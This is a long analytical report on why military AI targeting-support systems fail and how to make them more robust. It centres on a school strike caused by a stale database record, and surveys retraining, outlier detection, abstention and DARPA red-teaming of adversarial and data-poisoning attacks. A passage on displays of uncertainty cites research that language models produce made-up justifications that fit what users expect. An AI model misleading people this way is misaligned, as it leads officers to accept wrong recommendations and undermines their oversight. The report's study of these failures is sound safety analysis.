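That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the GAO had warned of long-standing deficiencies. The problem was also wider than Minab. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

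The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, had limited time for this part of Iran. According to The New York Times (2026), the agency historically did not treat Iran's navy as a top priority and concentrated more on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. The newspaper also reported that Central Command officers used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

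The analyst's note is more useful than the images for locating the weak point, because it shows that somebody recognised the changes seven years before the strike, while the images show only that somebody could have recognised the school. A better image recognition model would have had to rediscover what an employee already knew. The more basic need was a way to get the correction into the database, or a rule requiring someone to recheck the record.

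A target list based on old records can contain many errors even if every entry was once correct. Suppose 0.5 percent of the listed buildings stop being military each year and nobody updates their records. After seven years, about 3.4 percent of the entries will be wrong (1 − 0.995⁷), or 34 in a list of 1,000. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and most of the mistaken entries wouldn't be schools. Planners who know the age of their records could estimate the actual rate before a war by rechecking a random sample.

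### The checks before the strike

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process from interviews with former military leaders. The compound would have been a *deliberate target*, chosen in advance from a list that the military has built over decades and that its lawyers can examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did.

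These checks may not have been independent, because lawyers, planners and reviewers could all have relied on the same old record. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility has no reason to object to it being on the list.

Another step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before first-day strikes would be unthinkable, but it is unknown whether Central Command vetted the Minab target.

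Fewer people were also available for extra checks. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people after 2022 to reduce civilian harm, Crootof writes. Fewer than 20 remained after Hegseth's cuts, according to Erfan's summary. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. If comparing one target with fresh images and public listings takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over six working days, but one person would need more than 12 weeks. A team of ten might therefore have had time for the checks even in a rush, though it might not have chosen to check this target.

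Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the sources said, but it did not flag the record for Minab.

CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account. According to The New Arab, three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike.

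Both accounts could be true. The target-development platform may not have been Maven, or it may have shown a general warning about the record's age without indicating that the building now looked like a school. But it matters whether a warning appeared. If none did, the staff relied on the software for a check it didn't perform. If one did and officers overrode it, more alerts of the same kind might change nothing.

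### The dispute over blame

Albergotti argues against blaming AI. People gathered the intelligence, missed the changes in the images and failed to put public information about the school into the database. Software can compare far more images and listings than analysts can, and even an internet search might have prevented the strike. On this view, the military used too little AI to check its old targets.

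Two former officials who know the systems well give this view some support. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a person made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

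Albergotti's argument is persuasive about where the error began, since the database was wrong long before language models entered Maven, but less so about what happened on the day of the strike. Albergotti wrote in March, before the reports that staff had expected Maven to flag stale data. A person's approval also doesn't show how much software influenced the decision. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but Erfan's longer summary of Bloomberg's investigation doesn't include that claim.

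Others argue that fast software made an old mistake lethal. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. (Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes further than the article itself.) Crootof argues that AI can spread the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed and scale, though she considers the Pentagon's process for choosing targets the real problem.

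The timing of the Minab strike lends some support to the argument about speed. The school was sending its pupils home when the missiles struck. Many parents said they were first notified half an hour or less before the attack, and one teacher reached enough families for 14 of her 22 pupils to leave in time. A strike a few hours later would still have destroyed the wrong building, but it might have killed far fewer people.

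This doesn't show that Maven caused the strike to happen that morning. The CSIS comparison implies that US forces could have struck about 100 targets that day without Maven. The compound might have been among them, since sinking Iran's navy was one of Trump's main aims, or it might have been left for a later day. The military hasn't published its ranking of the targets.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault. That division of labour is reasonable if the contract and the training made it clear to users, since a supplier of mapping software can't know what every building in Iran contains. But some users apparently thought Maven was supposed to find such deficiencies, and a supplier has some influence over what its users believe.

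After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it isn't an admission of fault, since companies often add protection after an accident they didn't cause. Whether the function would have worked at Minab depends on which sources it could access. With only the official database, it might have flagged the age of the images but missed the analyst's note. With access to public listings, it might have found the school.

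The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, Anzalone reports. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself but had not verified it thoroughly enough to learn that it was a working school, a failure it described as reckless. The finding concerns how thoroughly the attackers were obliged to check the target under the law of war, whatever software they used. It does not establish that they knew they were killing children, and it is not a court's verdict.

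### Whether stale data makes a system brittle

| Possible weak point | Patriot, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model or rules | Very broad missile criteria, a false missile track | No published evidence that a model misread an image |
| Data | No IFF reply from the Tornado | School still recorded as a military building |
| Links between systems | A battery without its communications equipment | Analyst's note in an unconnected tool |
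| Organisation | Crews trained to trust the screen | Few reviewers, little time, unclear vetting |

Patriot fits the definition of brittleness well because it performed well against ballistic missiles but failed when it had to distinguish friendly jets from them. The software worked as programmed, but software can do that and still be brittle, as with a fuel calculator that ignores headwinds.

Minab is harder to classify. The former officials who told O'Connor that AI had worked as programmed in Iran added that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. If "the system" means Maven's software, it produced a wrong target because it was given a wrong entry. If that made the software brittle, every database would be brittle and the word would have little use. Calling it brittle could also lead to the wrong repair, because retraining an image model would not have connected the analyst's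 tool to MIDB.

But commanders rely on the whole process, including the database, the reviewers and the timetable. That process must pick out military targets even when records are several years old, because the military knows that it has many such records. If the process works with fresh records but fails without warning on old ones, it is brittle in an important way, even if no component has a fault. A claim that a targeting system is robust should therefore include the maximum age of the data it covers, just as a claim about a detector should include the weather conditions.

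CNN's account, if correct, would change the judgement again. Software that displayed repeated warnings about old intelligence would have degraded visibly, as it should. The organisation would have been the brittle part, because it couldn't slow down when it received the warnings.

The organisation also had no rule for what to do after a disaster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that nothing requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause has military disadvantages, particularly on the first day of a war, when the enemy can use it to hide or shoot back, but it could be narrow. Once staff learned that an old record had led to a strike on a school, they could have suspended strikes only on fixed targets with equally old records and continued with the rest. After the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot units at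 least changed their procedures within days, though this did not prevent the second loss.

### What a reconstruction can prove

A good reconstruction of a single failure can prove that a certain path to disaster exists. The 2003 case showed that Patriot can shoot down a friendly aircraft even with a trained crew at the screen. The analyst's note, if the reports are right, shows that correct information may not reach the people who need it even when somebody in the organisation has it.

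However, a single case can't show how often old images lead to mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 first-day targets were based on images at least five years old, and 199 of those targets were still military. Old images would then look like the obvious cause of the disaster at Minab, although a planner who relied on them would have been right 99.5 percent of the time. Checking them all could still be worth the effort, given the harm done by one mistake.

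Reconstructions are also a poor basis for dividing blame. At Minab, a linked database, a careful reviewer, a working alert or a later strike might each have prevented most of the deaths. The absence of any one of these can therefore look like *the* cause, and people tend to choose the one that suits their argument. A critic of AI can accurately point to the missing alert from Maven, a supplier to the database, and an opponent of Hegseth to the staff cuts.

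Even the basic facts of a well-studied accident can support opposite lessons. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification. Crootof sees automation bias instead, because by her account the ship's system had given the Iranian airliner the symbol of a fighter and the crew believed it. Both may be partly right, since a display can show a wrong label next to correct data. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing while some of the crew reported it descending.

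Records that could settle part of the dispute over Minab probably exist. The targeting software's logs might show when the school entered the strike plan, whether a warning appeared, who opened the school's record and how long they looked at it. Rechecking a few hundred other first-day targets would show whether the school was a rare exception or whether many other entries were also out of date but happened to be for sites with fewer people inside.

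## Trials of measures to make systems more robust

Armed forces can make an AI decision-support system more robust by changing its models, the system around the models, or how people work with it. The most detailed published figures are on faster retraining and come from the US Navy's search for sea mines.

### Retraining a mine detector

Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar and cameras, and a recognition model picks out objects that may be mines. Operators of one such drone, the Lionfish, found during training that its software needed critical updates. They had to remove the software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later, according to a talk by Pentagon official Doug Beck (reported in Taylor, 2024).

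A Navy programme called Project AMMO replaced much of this with a set of connected software tools. Engineers can now see how each model is performing in the field, find its failures, retrain it and send out the corrected version. ExecutiveBiz names five companies that built the tools and reports a Pentagon figure that the tools cut update time by 97 percent at an exercise in autumn 2023. Domino Data Lab, one of the five, says deploying an update now takes six days instead of six months. That is also a cut of about 97 percent, so the two figures may describe the same result and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

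The programme has grown quickly. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports an award that widened the work beyond mines. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026) reports that Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million a year later, as the Navy was trying to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for the strait "in a week rather than a year". The Navy had no immediate comment.

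Robinson's estimate covers turnaround time but not accuracy. The week also can't begin until engineers have sonar images of Iranian mines with correct labels. Suppose it takes three weeks to collect the images, one to label them and one to test the new model. If the tools cut everything else from 26 weeks to one, the whole update takes six weeks instead of 31, which makes it about five times faster rather than 26.

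Testing could become the slowest step in updating a model. Retrained copies can behave differently in new conditions even when their ordinary test scores match, so each one needs its own test. If a proper test takes ten days and a new version arrives every six, the Navy has to leave some versions unused or deploy some without a proper test.

Retraining also can't remove every difficulty caused by the operating environment. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, describes how marine life clutters coastal waters and makes recognition worse. Another request, UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment* (2025), states that computer vision for unmanned vessels "rarely performs as intended". People who write such requests have reason to stress the problem, but the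 2025 request dates from nearly two years after the successful exercise.

### Ukraine's shared data

Ukraine has tackled the slow part of retraining, which is getting labelled images. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform* describes a collection of five million labelled battlefield frames, which the ministry keeps expanding. A detector trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets, by day and by night.

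The ministry's figure of 70 percent seems to conflict with the drone maker Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front. Both could be right if they count different things. The ministry can most easily score its detector on targets that someone has found in the video. Suppose 100 Russian vehicles are near the front and 35 are so well hidden that nobody sees them. A detector that finds 70 percent of the other 65 finds about 45 of the 100. The ministry also gives no false alarm rate, so an officer can't tell from its figure how far to trust an alert.

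*Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (The Star, 2026) reports that Ukraine began to open its battlefield data to allies in March 2026, on a platway where they can train models without receiving the sensitive material. Britain signed an agreement in August to become the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The first trial close to use involves a different sort of product, which turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to detect intruders at a military site (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*).

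The best evidence that battlefield data helps comes from drones that steer themselves during the last part of an attack. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), the researcher Kateryna Bondar estimates that hitting a target often takes one or two of these drones instead of eight or nine. However, locking on to a target that an operator has already chosen is easier than finding one, and the lock can still go wrong. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that operators double-check because trees confuse the algorithms and the glint of a puddle can pass for a vehicle.

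Sharing one collection of pictures also carries a risk. More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models on a related platform, Brave1 Dataroom (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*). If the Russians find a disguise that is missing from the shared pictures, it may fool many of those companies' models at once. An army that doesn't want its detectors to fail together would have to train some of them on other data.

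### Varied and simulated training pictures

Developers can also prepare a model in advance for unfamiliar conditions. They can add training pictures from other terrain, alter existing ones to imitate fog or blur, or generate new ones from a 3D model of a launcher.

This can reduce performance somewhat in ordinary conditions. For example, the program that found 98 percent of trucks in clear weather and 50 percent in fog might find 96 percent and 80 percent after training on simulated fog. Where one day in ten is foggy, its average detection rate would rise from about 93 to 94 percent. Where one day in a hundred is foggy, the average would fall from 97.5 to about 96 percent, and a buyer who looked only at that number would reject the change. But the enemy would lose much of the advantage of moving in fog, because the program would then miss 20 percent of trucks instead of 50 percent.

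Even broadly trained models perform worse in new conditions, and training on one distortion may not help with another. A fair trial should therefore test models in conditions deliberately left out of training. If training on simulated fog and rain improves a detector's score in real fog and rain but not in dust, it has covered two more conditions without making the detector more robust to unforeseen ones.

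### Noticing that a picture is unfamiliar

Since no training set covers everything, developers can add a second program that warns when a picture differs from those the model learned from. It takes the list of numbers that the model computes from each picture and measures how far that list lies from the usual ones:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here *z* is the new picture's list, μ is the average list in training, and Σ measures how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If the list has only one number, the formula gives its distance from the average in standard deviations. For example, if the training average is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the new picture's number is 18, the distance is 4, which is very unusual.

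Somebody must then choose the distance at which the program gives a warning. Suppose it flags 5 percent of familiar pictures and 80 percent of unfamiliar ones. On a day with 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar, it gives 80 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Analysts would soon ignore them. If the unit then moves and half of its 10,000 daily pictures are unfamiliar, the program flags 4,250, and its warning rate rises from about 6 percent to more than 42. A single warning meant little at the old location, but the rise is a clear sign that the model is working in unfamiliar conditions. A commander could then stop relying on the model until somebody has tested it there.

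The method has a weakness that matters for military imagery. If clouds change a model's list of numbers relatively little, as Lehmann and colleagues suspect, a warning program that uses the same list will miss them. It will also miss good decoys, because a convincing wooden launcher is built to look like a real one. A separate cloud detector or a check of the weather report could help with the clouds.

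### Letting the model abstain

A model can also pass a case to a person instead of answering when its confidence is below a set threshold. Raising the threshold normally lowers both *coverage*, the share of cases the model answers, and *selective error*, the share of those answers that are wrong.

In the following hypothetical example, a detector has to label 1,000 vehicles. The last column assumes that staff get 16 percent of the remaining cases wrong, since the analysts in the 2024 comparison with Maven got 84 percent right.

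| Software answers if its confidence is at least | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective error | Cases left to staff | Total errors, software and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 0 | 110 |
| 60% | 950 | 85 | 8.9% | 50 | 93 |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 | 72 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 | 90 |

The software's own error rate is lowest at the strictest setting, but the software and staff together make more errors than at the 80 percent setting. This is because the strictest setting hands staff 300 more cases, which the software would get wrong 10 percent of the time and staff 16 percent. The software should abstain only on cases where staff would do better.

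Staff time also limits how often the system can abstain. At three minutes a case, staff need ten hours to review the 200 doubtful vehicles at the 80 percent setting, and 25 hours to review those at the 95 percent setting. If they have only five hours, even the 80 percent setting leaves half of the doubtful vehicles unexamined, and staff will miss any launchers among them.

Abstention stops helping when a system's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy, as happened in Lehmann and colleagues' tests with heavy cloud. If 300 of the 500 answers given at the strictest setting were wrong, the selective error (the share of given answers that are wrong) would be 60 percent. A confidence threshold chosen in clear weather is therefore safe only if there is another way to detect that the weather has changed.

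Language models can also abstain, by answering that the documents don't settle a question. That would help with invented facts, but the briefs in MA-Bench failed mostly by leaving facts out. Abstaining doesn't help there, because when a fact is missing there is no doubtful sentence for the model to withhold.

### What DARPA has published

The measures so far mainly concern natural changes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, has run two programmes on deliberate attacks. In the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), researchers studied how an opponent might alter an image, or put a pattern on a real object, so that a model overlooks or mislabels the object.

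According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences against attempts to trick AI systems tend to work only against the specific attack they were designed for. Budget papers quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) call these defences "brittle" and attribute this to their narrow focus and to weak testing.

GARD produced tools that anyone can use, including a virtual test range called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of photographs of deceptive patterns in real scenes, and sample defences for researchers to practise on. Matt Turek of DARPA said in 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's summary of the programme contains no figure for how much better a protected model performs. The tools make such measurements possible and repeatable,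 but a buyer would still have to run them on the model in question.

The second programme, SABER, tests complete systems under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers have mostly tried attacks in simulations or carefully controlled physical settings, and that nobody has demonstrated them in practice under operational conditions. It concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This should make both sides of the debate more cautious, because attacks that work in a laboratory may fail in dust or at long range, and systems that have never failed this way may never have been seriously attacked.

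SABER is building a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process of building the model. The plan covers about two years: four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, a repeat with drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for part of the work.

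DARPA has described its plan for SABER but seems to have published no results yet. Even good results would apply only indirectly to an AI-DSS, because SABER tests robot vehicles, which have no staff to deceive and no target database. Its method should transfer more easily than its scores, since a red team for Maven could examine the same chain of sensors, links and models, as well as the people who read the screen.

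### Checks on records, sensors and links

A date stamp and an automatic check could help with failures like the one at Minab. Suppose a program checks the earlier list of 1,000 targets, 34 of which are no longer military, by comparing each record's age with recent images and public listings. If it flags 80 percent of the outdated records and 10 percent of the sound ones, it would produce about 27 correct flags and 97 false ones. At half an hour per record, staff would need 62 hours to examine the flagged records, compared with 500 hours for the whole list.

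Seven outdated records would still go undetected. The value of the check that Palantir added to Maven after the strike will likewise depend on how many bad records it catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. It will also depend on what officers do with the flags, since by CNN's account the military ignored repeated warnings at Minab. The software could block a flagged target until somebody records a reason for approving it, but that takes time even when the record is correct.

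Adding sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Project AMMO's software combines side-scan sonar, which uses sound, with cameras, which use light. Muddy water obscures a camera's view but hardly affects sonar. A mine-shaped rock may look like a mine on sonar but like a rock in a photograph. The camera has to come close to the object, however, so photographing every sonar contact slows the search. If a drone finds 200 contacts in a day and each photograph takes five minutes, the photographs take almost 17 hours. Operators could instead photograph only the contacts that the sonar model classifies with low confidence.

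The main remedy for units that lose contact with headquarters is a model that runs on their own computers. The UxSAI request lists two obstacles: limited computing power and the difficulty of sending new models over the air. The difficulty of sending models makes fast retraining less useful at the front. If a new version comes out every six days, a unit out of contact for two weeks misses at least two updates. Royal Australian Air Force guidance calls for realistic tests and user feedback under such conditions. The tests should use the old model that the unit would have.

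When the local model fails too, the unit needs a manual fallback, such as the whiteboard maps at Project Convergence. A targeting cell that practises working by hand one day a month gives up about 5 percent of its time with the software.

### Three questions for a commander

Probasco and colleagues offer commanders three questions to ask about any AI-DSS. CSET later published these questions in a longer report. The first, on *scope*, is how well everyone understands what the system should and shouldn't do. The second, on *data*, is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. The third, on *human-machine interaction*, is how operators understand the output and what the people and the machine can do together.

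The questions about scope, data and interaction can be applied to the mine detector. Suppose a ship arrives in the Strait of Hormuz with a model trained in the Baltic. The model is meant to find Russian mines in cold northern water, so the strait is outside its scope. The crew would ask how many confirmed Iranian mines were in the training data. They would also ask whether a blank patch on the screen means that the drone found nothing there or that it never searched there. A crew could ask all this in ten minutes, and the answers would show that the model needs a local test before a ship relies on it.

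But Probasco and colleagues present the questions as a framework and report no trial of whether they improve decisions. The questions also have no pass mark, so a supplier and a sceptical officer could answer them differently. A trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe 20 past systems to two groups of officers, give only one group the questions, and compare how well the groups predict which systems failed.

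The paper's practical recommendations are about people. It advises commanders to set the time, place and purpose for which a unit may use the software, and to keep that permission reversible. The recommendations draw on existing military routines, such as rules of engagement and weapons safety programmes. Those routines are familiar and have lasted, so there is reason to expect that units could carry out the advice, but this does not show how many errors it would prevent.

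**Narrow scope** makes testing manageable. Probasco and colleagues worry about language-model products that developers present as a "battle buddy" for everything from literature searches to sending orders to a vehicle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco prefer limited AI tools to one large agent that "does it all". By the earlier formula, showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 299 faultless tests in each set of conditions. A tool with one task and ten sets of conditions needs 2,990 tests, and an assistant with 50 such tasks needs 149,500. However, a narrow tool can't help with questions nobody foresaw, which are common in war. A sensible compromise is to let a general assistant draft and search freely but allow only tested tools for steps that lead to a strike.

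**Operator certification** would combine classes, supervised practice and, for people involved in lethal decisions, an examination. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs a training programme that Probasco and colleagues call an early leader. The West Point cadets' better resistance to wrong advice suggests that training helps but doesn't prove it. Certification also conflicts with fast updates. If each of Maven's 100,000 users spent one day learning a new version, every update would take about 450 working years. Forces will probably have to certify a much smaller group, such as those who nominate and approve targets, and give everyone else a short notice of what has changed.

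**Displays of uncertainty** help only if the figures they show are right. Explanations can also mislead. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes produce made-up justifications that fit what the user expects, and that these can lead people to accept wrong recommendations. An officer can check facts such as the age of an image and the number of independent sources if the screen shows them, while a fluent paragraph about why the target is valid may only make the officer more confident.

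**An independent reviewer** catches mistakes that the first officer missed but also rejects some valid targets. In the earlier example, an officer who received 80 valid targets and 20 mistakes approved 76 of the valid targets and 4 of the mistakes. A second officer with the same skill, judging those independently, would reject about four of the valid targets and three of the mistakes. If both officers read the same outdated record, the second review stops almost no mistakes, so the reviewer should see the original evidence and, ideally, make a judgement before seeing the recommendation.

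All these measures depend on commanders keeping them in place under pressure. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel's targeting systems had extensive human oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. One source said, "We didn't go through them one by one." Rules that commanders follow only in quiet periods do little for robustness, because conditions change most when fighting intensifies.

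### The cost of waiting

Supporters of rapid adoption point out that people also die because of delay. While mines stay in a strait, for example, crews are at risk and trade suffers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that large human staffs with careful procedures have made terrible mistakes too, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They argue that commanders should weigh the risks of an AI-DSS against those of the slow, error-prone process it would replace. Probasco and colleagues mention a rule made famous by the American general Colin Powell, that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70 percent of the information, because waiting for more often means deciding too late. The point about lateness is sound, although nobody can measure those percentages in a real battle.

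The harm from delaying a strike to run a check depends on the target. Suppose a staff receives 100 reports of launchers, five of them wrong, and a ten-minute check would catch three of the five. If launchers drive away at random after an average of 40 minutes, about 22 percent will leave during the check (1 − e^(−10/40)). The staff avoids three wrong strikes but loses about 21 real launchers, some of which may go on to fire at a town. A faster check would help a lot here, and software that compares sources in seconds could provide it. The law of war still requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target, but less may be feasible when time is short.

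For a building, the same ten minutes costs almost nothing, and staff can do most of the checking before a war begins.
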